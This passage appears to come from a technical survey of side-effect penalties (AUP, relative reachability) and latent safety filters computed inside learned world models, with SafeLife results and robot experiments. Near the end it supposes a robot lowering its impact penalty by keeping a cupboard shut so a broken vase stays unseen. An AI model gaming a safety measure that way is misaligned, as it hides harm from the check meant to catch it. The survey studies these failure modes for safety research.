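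The best-known model of this kind is in MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. The model learns to predict rewards, values and the system's own choice of moves, but does not have to predict observations. Grimm and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such models as correct about value even when they are wrong about what the agent would observe.

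Training a model to predict its own latent states does not fix this. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that if an encoder gives the same output for every input, the next latent state is perfectly predictable but contains no information. Zhu prefers the standard of control sufficiency, which requires that an agent using the latent state can perform as well as one using its whole history. This definition covers a range of tasks and environments, so the position-only encoder would fail it if one of the tasks involved putting flowers in the vase.

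### The guarantee AUP needs

For AUP, the model has to be value equivalent for the auxiliary rewards too. Let $V_i$ be the best return attainable on auxiliary reward $R_i$ in the real environment, and suppose that the model evaluates $R_i$ itself correctly. The requirement is that for every state, every action and every $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[V_i(s') \mid s,a\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V_i(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

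If this holds, $V_i$ satisfies the equation that defines optimal value inside the model. That equation has only one solution, so the model's optimal values for $R_i$ are the true ones. Every $Q_i$ and the penalty are then correct.

In the terms of Grimm and colleagues, the designer adds each $V_i$ to $\mathcal{V}$ and the policies that pursue the auxiliary rewards to $\Pi$. Those policies are not enough, because the penalty also evaluates actions they never take. A robot that pursues "vase intact" from A does not use the passage while the vase is whole. A model could therefore give the correct value for that policy and still predict that the passage leaves the vase unharmed, which would eliminate the penalty. $\Pi$ has to cover every action in every state, which takes only as many policies as there are actions.

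No learned model will meet the requirement exactly. Suppose that each estimated value $\tilde{Q}_i$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true $Q_i$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Big|\,\big|\tilde{Q}_i(s,a) - \tilde{Q}_i(s,\varnothing)\big| - \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|\,\Big| \le \big|\tilde{Q}_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a)\big| + \big|\tilde{Q}_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| \le 2\epsilon.$$

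Averaging over the auxiliary rewards cannot increase the error, so the whole penalty is within $2\epsilon$ of its true value. The error is largest when the model overestimates one action value and underestimates the other. The position-only model does this in the vase example. It assigns "vase intact" a value of 7 for both actions, while the true values are 10 for waiting and 1 for the passage. The errors of 3 and 6 add up, so the penalty for that reward is 9 too low.

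Turner and colleagues' original 2019 formula is more sensitive to errors in the estimated values because it divides the summed penalty by the sum of the no-op values, which the agent must also estimate. If the true scaled penalty is $p$ and the model's average no-op value is $\bar{q}$, the error in the penalty can reach $(2+p)\,\epsilon/\bar{q}$. The penalty could therefore be very inaccurate when the agent has little left to attain, even if its value estimates are fairly accurate.

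With $\beta = 1$ and the penalty computed on true states, the vase robot's detour beats the passage by 4.4. The passage takes one step and the detour two, so errors of up to $2\epsilon$ per step can shift the comparison by at most $6\epsilon$. The robot therefore still takes the detour if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.73.

Small errors in a model's one-step predictions can accumulate. If the model's expected next value of $V_i$ is wrong by at most $\delta$, the error in $Q_i$ can be as large as $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is $9\delta$, so $\delta$ has to stay below about 0.08 for the robot's choice to be safe. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the default in Turner and colleagues' 2019 grids, the error can reach $249\delta$, although the values can then be as high as 250.

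### Accuracy away from the task

AUP needs accurate values for policies the agent does not normally follow, and experiments suggest that MuZero's learned model is least accurate for such policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards from the real environment. Predictions for the agent's own policy were accurate over short horizons but worsened over longer ones. Predictions also tended to be less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

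He and colleagues then let the agents search for good actions in the learned model without guidance from the learned policy. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Computing $Q_i$ requires a similar search for the best way to pursue a different reward. These errors occurred with the reward the models were trained on, so there is little reason to expect better results for auxiliary rewards they were not trained on.

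More training of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the MuZero loss and related losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. The corrections it proposes would make the model more reliable for whichever values the designer chose to train on.

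Another option is to accept inaccurate values and adjust the penalty strength based on results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three key limitations of AUP: it needs optimal auxiliary values, has no principled way to choose the penalty strength, and gives no formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Its method replaces the values with arbitrary scoring functions and tunes the penalty strength during operation, which bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help when the scores are noisy but informative, but not with the position-only encoder, for which no useful penalty strength exists.

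### Why covering the rewards linearly is not enough

A model trained on a few basic auxiliary rewards may not give the right AUP values for their weighted sums. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so value equivalence on the basic rewards extends to their weighted sums. But AUP uses optimal values, and the optimal policy changes with the reward. From A, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the vase robot can attain 9 on "at B" and 9 on "at C", but still only 9 on the sum of the two rewards, because it cannot be in both places at once.

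A model can be exactly right about each of two rewards and still be wrong about their sum. Suppose there are two prizes, and an action leads with equal probability to a room with only the first or a room with only the second. The model instead predicts an equal chance of an empty room and a room where the agent may take either prize but not both.

| Reward | Real expected value | Value in the model |
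|---|---|---|
| first prize | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second prize | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| either prize | 1 | 0.5 |

The model passes every test based on the separate prizes but gives "either prize", whose reward is the sum of theirs, half its correct value. This matters for designs like the SafeLife variants that used random weighted sums of latent coordinates as auxiliary rewards. If the agent computed those values in a learned model, it could be accurate on each coordinate but wrong on the sums. The designer has to include the optimal value function of every auxiliary reward the penalty uses, or enough functions to span them all.

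Even then, the guarantee covers only the calculation, not the choice of auxiliary rewards.

### The matching condition for relative reachability

RR over latent states needs a different guarantee. The latent model's reachability has to match what the agent can really do when it starts in one fiber and tries to enter another. Write $\phi^{-1}(z)$ for the fiber of latent state $z$. The condition is that, for every pair of latent states,

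$$R_Z(z;z') = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;\,\phi^{-1}(z'))}\Big] \quad \text{for every } x \in \phi^{-1}(z),$$

where $N_\pi$ now counts the steps until the agent first enters the fiber of $z'$. The words "for every $x$" are demanding, because every true state in a fiber must have the same access to every other fiber. The robot with jammed wheels breaks this condition, since it shares a fiber with a robot that can still leave B. If $R_Z$ is only approximately right, with errors of at most $\epsilon$, RR is wrong by at most $2\epsilon$, by the same argument as for AUP.

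An abstraction that meets $\phi_{\text{model}}$ satisfies the matching condition, because entering a given fiber is a goal that depends only on latent states. The position-only encoder therefore satisfies it too, and its RR of 0 for the passage is correct for reaching fibers. The RR over true states is 0.5 because reaching A with the vase whole is a stricter goal than reaching the fiber "at A".

For latent RR to match RR on true states, an agent that can reach a fiber must be able to reach every state in it. With undiscounted reachability, it is enough to merge two states only if the agent can get from each to the other with certainty. Then it makes no difference which state in a fiber the agent enters, and latent RR equals true RR if each latent state is weighted by the size of its fiber.

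The vase robot can move between positions without touching the vase, so this rule allows an encoder to merge all three positions, but not a whole vase with a broken one. The resulting encoder has two latent states, "whole" and "broken", and gives the passage an RR of 0.5, the same as the full six-state calculation. It keeps the vase's condition, which the task doesn't require, but discards the robot's position, which the task does. A working agent would need both encoders, since it has to know its position to plan a route. With discounted reachability, the rule allows too much merging, because distances between positions then affect the penalty.

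### A proved parallel in planning for risk

None of these theorems shows that reward training ruins a penalty in practice, but a closely related result concerns risk. A risk-sensitive agent cares about more than its average return. For example, it may want to avoid rare large losses. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) asked whether such an agent can safely plan in a model that gives the correct average value of every policy.

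Kastner and colleagues give a counterexample with one state and two actions. Both actions have an average return of 0, but always choosing one of them produces returns spread evenly between −2 and 2. The model replaces this spread with a guaranteed return of 0. It is still properly value equivalent, but a risk-averse agent planning with it cannot tell which action to avoid. They then prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for objectives that depend on the average return alone. For agents that are strictly risk-sensitive, as they define it, they construct environments where planning in such a model loses at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible return from every starting state.

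Like a risk measure, an impact penalty uses information about the future that the average task return does not contain, and the available remedies are similar. A model that matches the whole distribution of returns works for every risk measure, but Kastner and colleagues found that learning one is intractable. In their practical version, the designer chooses statistics in advance and trains the model to preserve them. The model then supports the risk measures that depend on those statistics, much as an AUP model would support only the auxiliary rewards its designer had included. Matching the distribution of task returns would not protect a vase, though, because breaking it leaves that distribution unchanged.

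### Current bounds for learned world models

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bound the gap between real and latent returns for agents that learn an encoder, a model and a policy together. In slightly simplified notation, their bound for a policy is

$$\big|\text{real return} - \text{latent return}\big| \le L \cdot \frac{L_R/\gamma + K L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

$L_R$ is the model's average error in predicting the task reward, and $L_P$ is its average error in predicting the next latent state. The agent can measure both from its own experience. $L$ is the average episode length, and $K$ depends on how sharply rewards and transitions vary across the latent space. $D$ is the largest factor by which the policy raises the probability of any action relative to the policy that collected the data.

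The theorem requires $D$ to be less than $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the new policy can't raise any action's probability by more than about 11%, and a 5% rise nearly doubles the bound if the errors stay the same. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the limit is about 0.4%. These limits suit an agent that improves its task policy in small steps, but they exclude most policies that AUP has to evaluate. For example, the best policy for "vase intact" from A is to wait at every step, and if the robot waits 1% of the time while collecting data, $D$ is 100.

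Delgrange and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, states whose task values differ substantially stay apart in the latent space if the prediction errors are small. They tested this in a maze with two similar cells. Moving right brings the same reward from both, but moving up brings a large reward from one and a large loss from the other. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, merged the cells and settled for moving right, with a return of about 4.8. The Deep SPI agent kept them apart and earned about 8. The theorem would not guarantee that a whole vase and a broken one stay apart, because their task values are equal.

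The transition error $L_P$ does not depend on the task reward, so the same argument could apply to an auxiliary reward defined on latent states. For the argument to apply to the policies AUP evaluates, the agent would have to measure that error while following policies close to them, which means spending some of its training time pursuing the auxiliary rewards in the real environment.

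## Whether a penalty using a learned encoder has reduced unnamed side effects

The main direct evidence on whether a penalty that uses a learned encoder can reduce damage nobody has described to the agent is still the SafeLife experiment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner et al., 2020). Its agent spent part of its training in the real environment pursuing an auxiliary reward that came from a learned encoder. A year earlier, *SafeLife 1.0* had concluded that RR and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change over time.

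### The game and its side-effect score

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbors, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way. SafeLife adds an agent that can move in four directions, create or destroy a cell in any of those directions, or do nothing. The game suspends births and deaths in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking up to it.

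In the "append" tasks, the agent earns reward for gray cells in marked blue areas. In the "prune" task, it earns reward for removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. An agent trained only on the task tends to disrupt them, much as the robot in the earlier example breaks the vase.

Turner and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those the level would have had after the same number of steps undisturbed. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. The agent never received this score, and no term in its penalty referred to green cells.

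### From random frames to a penalty

In the first of three training stages, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, divided equally among eight levels. The frames it collected were used to train a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compressed each image to a single number and whose decoder tried to rebuild the image from that number. Before encoding a frame, Turner and colleagues reduced its resolution and converted its colors to intensities, so the encoder could distinguish green cells from others only by brightness and arrangement.

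The encoder's output then became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, the agent pursued this reward while a network learned the action values $Q_1$. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the task with an AUP penalty based on the fixed $Q_1$. The penalty strength $\beta$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty from the start may learn to do nothing. The whole procedure took five million steps, as many as the unpenalized agent, but used about 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 6.

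*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes AUP as a penalty on distance traveled in an embedding that has one coordinate for each auxiliary reward's attainable value. The SafeLife embedding has one coordinate. Two outcomes with the same attainable value share a point, however different the levels look, so the penalty itself treats an enormous number of states as the same. It was far from obvious that such a penalty would protect green cells.

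A theorem in the 2020 paper helps explain why the penalty can leave the agent free to move around. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another with certainty in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, and let $k$ be the larger number. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states then differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At SafeLife's $\gamma$ of 0.97, this limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step, about 4.7 for one that takes five steps to reverse, and about 33 for an irreversible one. Pushing a crate and pulling it back later therefore incurs only a small penalty. But because the theorem gives only an upper limit, irreversible damage can still incur no penalty if the auxiliary reward does not depend on it.

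### Results by task

Turner and colleagues tested four tasks, with 18 runs of the penalized agent on each, spread over four randomly generated sets of eight levels. They tuned the settings on the append-still-easy task alone and scored every agent on the levels it had trained on. The main comparison was with an unpenalized agent trained with PPO. They also included two other penalties as controls:

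- **Random projection.** This version of AUP uses a random weighted sum of the reduced image as its auxiliary reward, with no encoder.
- **State distance.** This penalty charges the agent for roughly the number of cells that differ from the starting state.

The table gives AUP's side effects as a share of the unpenalized agent's.

| Task | AUP side effects | AUP reward | Random projection | State distance |
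|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher than unpenalized | slight reduction in side effects | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower than unpenalized | slightly worse than AUP on both measures | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| append-spawn (random sources of yellow cells) | 39% | 111% of unpenalized | 52% of side effects, same reward as AUP | usually no reward at all |
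| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same | no reduction | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

The encoder's reward reduced damage in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. The append-spawn result is the most impressive because those levels keep changing by themselves. The state-distance agent wandered erratically in them and usually failed the task. Its penalty has the flaw of the starting-state baseline, since it punishes the agent for yellow cells that would have appeared anyway.

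The other three tasks use static levels, where the agent causes almost every change to the grid. Without anyone specifying a particular harm, the state-distance penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of these tasks and about as much in the third, although the agent always earned less reward with it. So the learned encoder's advantage in static levels was that it preserved more of the task reward, not that it detected damage a simple comparison of states would miss.

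One sentence in the 2020 paper states that the random-projection agent did extremely poorly on append-spawn, which contradicts both the reported 48% reduction and the paper's discussion. The table follows the reported reduction and the discussion.

The 27.8% figure is also uncertain. In a second set of runs on append-still-easy, the agent with default settings achieved 98% of the unpenalized agent's return and caused just over half as much in side effects. These runs used three sets of levels and averaged the last 100 episodes. Turner and colleagues found that results depended on which levels the generator produced, and a reviewer of their submission noted large overlaps between the main results. There is good evidence that the penalty reduced side effects, but much weaker evidence of how large a reduction to expect.

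### Larger encoders and more levels

Turner and colleagues varied the number of latent dimensions (1, 4, 16 or 64) and the number of training levels (8, 16, 32, or a new level for every episode) in append-still-easy. At each number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent. But side effects tended to increase with more levels and, for most numbers of levels, with more latent dimensions.

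The second finding may not mean that a coarser encoder is safer, because adding dimensions also changed the auxiliary reward from the encoder's output to a random weighted sum of its coordinates. The agents learned these sums less well, so their action values were probably less accurate. Another reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission pointed out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger latent space from that of poorly learned values.

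When the encoder had only one latent dimension, the agent's reward fell as the number of levels rose, perhaps because a single number cannot usefully describe so many different levels. A penalty using a 16-dimensional encoder could still cut side effects substantially without reducing return, even when every episode took place in a new level. The best encoder size therefore seems to depend on how varied the environment is, and a result from eight levels may not carry over to a more varied setting.

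Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, since extra rewards had helped in the 2019 grids. But the encoder in these runs output only one number, so each additional reward was either that number or a rescaled copy of it. The extra rewards added no new goals, only more networks estimating much the same values. These runs therefore can't show whether a more varied set of auxiliary rewards would have protected the green cells better.

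The agent became more cautious when the final penalty strength $\beta$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values it learned to stop moving altogether.

### Whether optimal values rise and fall together

Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary reward was enough because destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value of many different rewards, and such an event usually lowers the value of any single reward too. The common-currency argument about power leads to a similar prediction. Turner and colleagues also suggest that correlated values would explain why Schaul and colleagues could train one network to predict values for many goals.

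Some of the results support this. The encoder's reward helped in three tasks on which nobody had tuned it, and the random projection, a very different reward, removed almost half of the damage in append-spawn. But the choice of reward clearly mattered, which it hardly would if optimal values were strongly correlated across rewards in general. The random projection achieved little in the other tasks, and the penalty did not reduce side effects at all when the task reward served as the auxiliary reward.

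The random projection's failures are inconclusive, because its action values may have been hard to learn. The task reward's failure is harder to dismiss, because the agents did learn to pursue that reward. It suggests that the correlation holds only among certain rewards. Rewards that depend on live cells across the screen may lose value together when the agent destroys a green pattern, while a reward for gray cells in blue areas is unaffected.

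The type of auxiliary reward may affect how many rewards a penalty needs. Suppose an action eliminates a random half of the final states an agent could choose between. If an auxiliary reward gives each state an independent random value, the highest-valued state survives half the time, and the most reward the agent can get then stays the same. With five such rewards, the chance that this happens for all of them is 1/32, or about 3%. This may partly explain why the 2019 grids needed several rewards. If a reward instead adds up contributions from every part of the screen, each destroyed pattern can lower the total, so a single reward may be enough.

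The encoder's output may have worked like such a sum, but Turner and colleagues did not establish which features of the screen it tracked. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the random projection is exactly a sum over the screen and did worse in every task.

A direct test of the hypothesis would record how much each action changes $Q_1$ and how much damage it does, then repeat this for many auxiliary rewards. The 2020 paper contains no such measurement. One reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission was unconvinced by what appears to be this explanation, partly because it conflated variation between auxiliary rewards with variation between harmful actions. If one reward registers most harmful actions but always misses certain ones, adding different rewards should help, unless every reward misses the same actions.

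### Whether the penalty acted as reward shaping

Turner and colleagues also raise the possibility that the penalty worked as reward shaping, meaning extra reward that helps an agent learn its task faster. This would be surprising, because shaping normally requires knowledge of the task and the auxiliary reward was arbitrary. But the learning curves offer some support, since the penalized agent started learning the task 1.1 million steps late and still reached the unpenalized agent's final return at about the same time as that agent did in append-still-easy and append-spawn.

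Faster learning could reduce side effects indirectly, because an agent that finishes its task sooner has less time to damage anything. In append-spawn, the penalized agent's episodes were 67% as long as the unpenalized agent's. If damage were proportional to time, its side effects would also have been 67% of the unpenalized agent's, but they were 39%, so shorter episodes could explain about half of the reduction.

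Shorter episodes cannot explain the reduction in side effects in append-still. By the end of training, the penalized agent's episodes there lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent's, and it earned less reward. It still caused only 63% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent. Shaping is therefore a plausible explanation for the gains in reward, but a poor one for the reduction in side effects.

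General caution is another possible explanation. AUP discourages any action that changes the auxiliary value, and an agent that acts less will cause less damage. The long episodes and low reward in append-still fit this account. A useful control would apply a fixed penalty to every action except the no-op, set so that the total penalty matched AUP's. If that agent caused as much damage as the unpenalized one, the content of the auxiliary reward must matter. The five conditions in the 2020 paper did not include this control. The closest was the random projection, which used almost the same procedure as AUP and left side effects unchanged in prune-still-easy. This is some evidence that the encoder contributed something specific, although the two penalties may have differed in size.

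In a later note on this work with colleagues, Turner says reward is often closer to a learning rate for each data point than to an incentive. On this view, how the penalty affects the course of training is part of the explanation, which makes the missing controls more important.

### What SafeLife shows about merged states

The SafeLife result weakens the claim that a penalty can help only if people supply the relevant features. Nobody specified which cells mattered, and the encoder reduced a grayscale image of the level to a single number, which is nothing like how a person would describe the level. The penalty still reduced damage that the task reward did not account for. This is the best experimental support for Turner's expectation that an arbitrary reward can reflect losses nobody named.

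However, the encoder was trained to reconstruct the image and was not shaped by reward. Reconstruction favors features that take up much of the screen, and green patterns are a visible part of these levels. A household vase might occupy only a few pixels, so an encoder that outputs one number could ignore it with almost no loss of accuracy.

The experiment also does not test the proof about merged states, because only the auxiliary reward came from the encoder. To test the proof's practical importance in SafeLife, a researcher could train an encoder only to predict the append reward, compute both the auxiliary values and the no-op outcomes from its latent states, and then measure the damage to green cells. The closest existing result comes from an agent that used the task reward as its auxiliary reward. Its networks had access to the full state, but its auxiliary reward depended only on what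 the task scored, and the penalty no longer protected the green cells. Critics of reward-shaped abstractions would predict this failure when the abstraction supplies the auxiliary reward, but the result provides no evidence about an abstraction that supplies the model.

AUP protects only the agent's own options, so *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes using the value functions of other agents with different abilities. Experiments in SafeLife cannot test whether this would help, because nobody else in the game uses the green cells.

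### Learned reversibility

No published experiment since 2020 appears to have computed AUP or RR inside a learned world model. The closest related work estimates whether an agent can undo its actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trace one such method to Grinsztajn and colleagues in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model on the order of observations and used it to steer agents away from irreversible actions.

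*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the estimator as a classifier that predicts whether a transition from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. It is trained on pairs of states that occur within a fixed window of time. If an agent sees many vases break and no broken ones become whole, the order of its observations shows that breakage is irreversible. The method needs no label for vases and no task reward, so it could in principle detect an unnamed harm. *When to Ask for Help* uses its own reversibility classifier more narrowly, to check whether an agent that learns without constant supervision has entered a state it cannot leave.

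According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), the fixed window limits judgments to a short horizon and misses longer routes back to an earlier state. The original method also applies a single threshold everywhere, which designers have to retune for each environment. *Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps, and penalizes the agent's value updates when they cross a threshold.

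Any estimate of reversibility depends on how the agent decides that it has returned to an earlier state. A robot whose encoder records only position can break a vase, return to its starting point and be in the same latent state as before. If the estimate uses latent states, the trip counts as fully reversible. A classifier that works from the camera image could distinguish the state before the break from the state after it, but only if the vase is in view and the classifier's learned features retain it.

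### Penalties and declared effects in language-model agents

Recent experiments with language-model agents have tested penalties against harms that someone has already named. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied an AUP-inspired penalty to text adventure games in which human annotators had marked ethical violations. Five smaller language models acted as judges and scored each available action on harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was the total amount by which an action's scores differed from those of the action with the fewest violations. In one game, with a target rate of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The result shows that a penalty in the form of AUP can be useful with current models, but the designers had told the judges what to look for.

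*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more direct penalty on agents that could do favors for one another. Some favors were traps that could harm an absent team. When the experimenters penalized favors that harmed the absent team, the rate of harm among trap favors fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from cooperating less. This penalty also requires a definition of the harm.

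Another approach is to label each tool an agent can use with information about its consequences. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models in a simulated office where each tool was labeled by whether it reads, changes or irreversibly alters something. The models learned to ask for confirmation before destructive actions, but the habit only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools. A model that never received the labels tied the habit to tool names and lost much of it when the names changed. In this case, the model had learned a feature that predicted harm on familiar tasks but did not represent what made the actions harmful.

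Declaring the effects by hand is also difficult. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. One author then rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, and only 75 ratings matched the original labels. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the change.

Their recovery experiments also show that comparing states can miss a loss. An agent creates a table in a database, another user adds a row to it, and the agent undoes its action by deleting the table. The user's row is gone, but the database is the same as it was before the agent acted. A penalty with a starting-state baseline would register no change, even with a perfect representation of the database.

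A test closer to SafeLife would use the list of harms only for scoring, not for computing the penalty, as Turner and colleagues did with the green cells. *Task Success Is Not Enough* offers a suitable benchmark, which its designers recommend for evaluating methods that reduce unauthorized changes. An experimenter could compute the penalty from a learned representation and count the damage using the benchmark's list of permitted changes.

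## What happens when a robot's world model omits the hazard

Robot safety filters give the closest current evidence on what happens when a safety calculation uses latent states that omit the hazard. A safety filter checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces those it predicts will lead to failure. A recent type of filter uses latent states alone to work out what the robot can still reach or avoid, as an impact penalty inside a world model would. The main difference is that designers tell the filter what to avoid by labeling examples of the failure, such as overheated wax or spilled rice, while an impact penalty has to limit harms that nobody has listed.

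The labels give a filter an advantage over a penalty. If a filter's representation causes it to fail even with the labels, a penalty using the same representation is unlikely to do better. A filter's success is weaker evidence about penalties, because it may be due to the labels.

### Reachability with a labeled hazard

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* introduced this type of filter. A world model first learns to predict latent states from recorded images and actions. People then mark which images show a failure, and a classifier learns to give each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, positive if the state is safe and negative if it has failed. The value of a latent state is

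$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state the model predicts after action $a$. If the predictions are certain, $V(z)$ is the lowest score along the best route the model offers. A negative value means that every route leads to failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, once a robot arm has yanked up the bottom of an open bag of candy, the candy will spill whatever the arm does next. The filter lets the controller act while the value stays above a threshold. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value.

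RR over latent states is calculated similarly, because latent reachability is also the best result any policy can achieve inside the model. The filter's calculation, however, covers only the labeled failures. Because it uses only latent states, the paper limits its assurance to failures the robot can avoid "in its representation of the world".

The method also assumes that the observation shows whether a failure has happened. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption for a later version of the filter. The assumption is reasonable for candy on a table, but many hazards are harder to see.

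### Wax over a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a hazard that an ordinary camera mostly misses. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The controller would have left it there, so the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on color images and another on color and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which the arm moved only up and down. The infrared camera supplied the failure labels for both models.

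The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with color images alone failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20. These results are for the best saved version of each filter, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

On average, the color filter took over from the controller before the wax overheated, at 0.587 on a scale where 0.75 marks overheating, although this varied widely between trials. But the fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hot plate.

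The model's predictions may explain why. Kim and colleagues compared 16-step predictions with held-out recordings. Both models missed real overheating in about 2% of cases, but the color model falsely predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan to safety and the color model still predicted a failure. If a model gives a score of −0.1 whether the arm lifts the pan or leaves it, the filter will take over, but its fallback policy will not favor lifting it.

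This failure matters for AUP because the penalty is zero whenever the model predicts the same damage for an action as for the no-op, however much damage it predicts. A model can therefore contain some information about a hazard and still be useless for comparing the action with the no-op.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues measured how much each kind of image reveals about safety with mutual information, which is the amount by which an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about a label $Y$. Dividing it by $H(Y)$, the uncertainty before the observation, gives a score from 0 (the observation reveals nothing) to 1 (it settles the label). They trained a simple linear probe to predict the label from the encoder's output, and used the bound

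$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{H(P,Q)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(P,Q)$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the probe's probabilities fit the labels.

| Input to the encoder | Wax: normalized mutual information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: normalized mutual information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color images | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Additional sensor alone | 0.801 (infrared) | 0.969 | 0.221 (touch) | 0.838 |
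| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.995 |

Accuracy greatly overstates how good the color images are for the wax task. About 10% of the outcomes in the prediction test were failures, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would be right about 90% of the time, even though its predictions would have zero normalized mutual information with the outcomes.

A low score does not show where the information was lost. The camera may have missed it, the encoder may have dropped it, or the latent state may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the wax task, the camera is the likely cause, because a color image shows melting but not temperature. Kim and colleagues also trained the wax encoders partly on the failure labels, so training favored keeping whatever the images revealed about overheating. The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them, because the wax test set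 was a tenth of only 40 recordings.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz et al.) points out that the score also doesn't account for how a missing quantity changes over time. And it requires a label, so a designer can use it to check whether an encoder captures a known harm, such as a broken vase, but not a harm nobody has thought of.

### A filter that avoids seeing the failure

Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that started cool on a hot patch of ground and had to leave before it overheated. Infrared images showed the vehicle's temperature throughout, but color images showed burn marks only after it had left the patch.

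The filter with infrared accelerated the vehicle off the patch in time, but the color filter stopped it on the patch, where it overheated. In the color model, driving away led to images of a burnt vehicle, so staying put seemed to avoid failure.

An impact penalty could penalize the wrong action in the same way. Suppose a robot breaks a vase inside a closed cupboard, and its latent state records the vase only when the door is open. If the model has learned that opening the door sometimes reveals a broken vase, the penalty may fall on opening the door instead of on the action that broke the vase. The robot can then reduce its penalty by keeping the cupboard shut. A longer memory would help only if the robot had observed something, such as a knock, that linked its earlier action to the damage.

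### Rice in an opaque bottle

The rice task shows the difference between recognizing a failure and predicting one. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. Color images score 0.962 in the table because spilled rice is easy to see on camera. But the camera could not show whether the bottle was full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gave some information about that.

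Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning that the latent state can represent the failure once it happens, but the robot cannot reliably predict it from earlier observations. The wax example has an estimation gap, because the observations do not show whether the failure is happening now. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the color model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch did this only once.

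An impact penalty is vulnerable to gaps in the model's predictions because it must be applied when the agent acts. An encoder that clearly distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one is not enough if the model cannot predict which movement will break the vase. As with the robot's jammed wheels, a penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline misses breakage that the model detects only afterwards.

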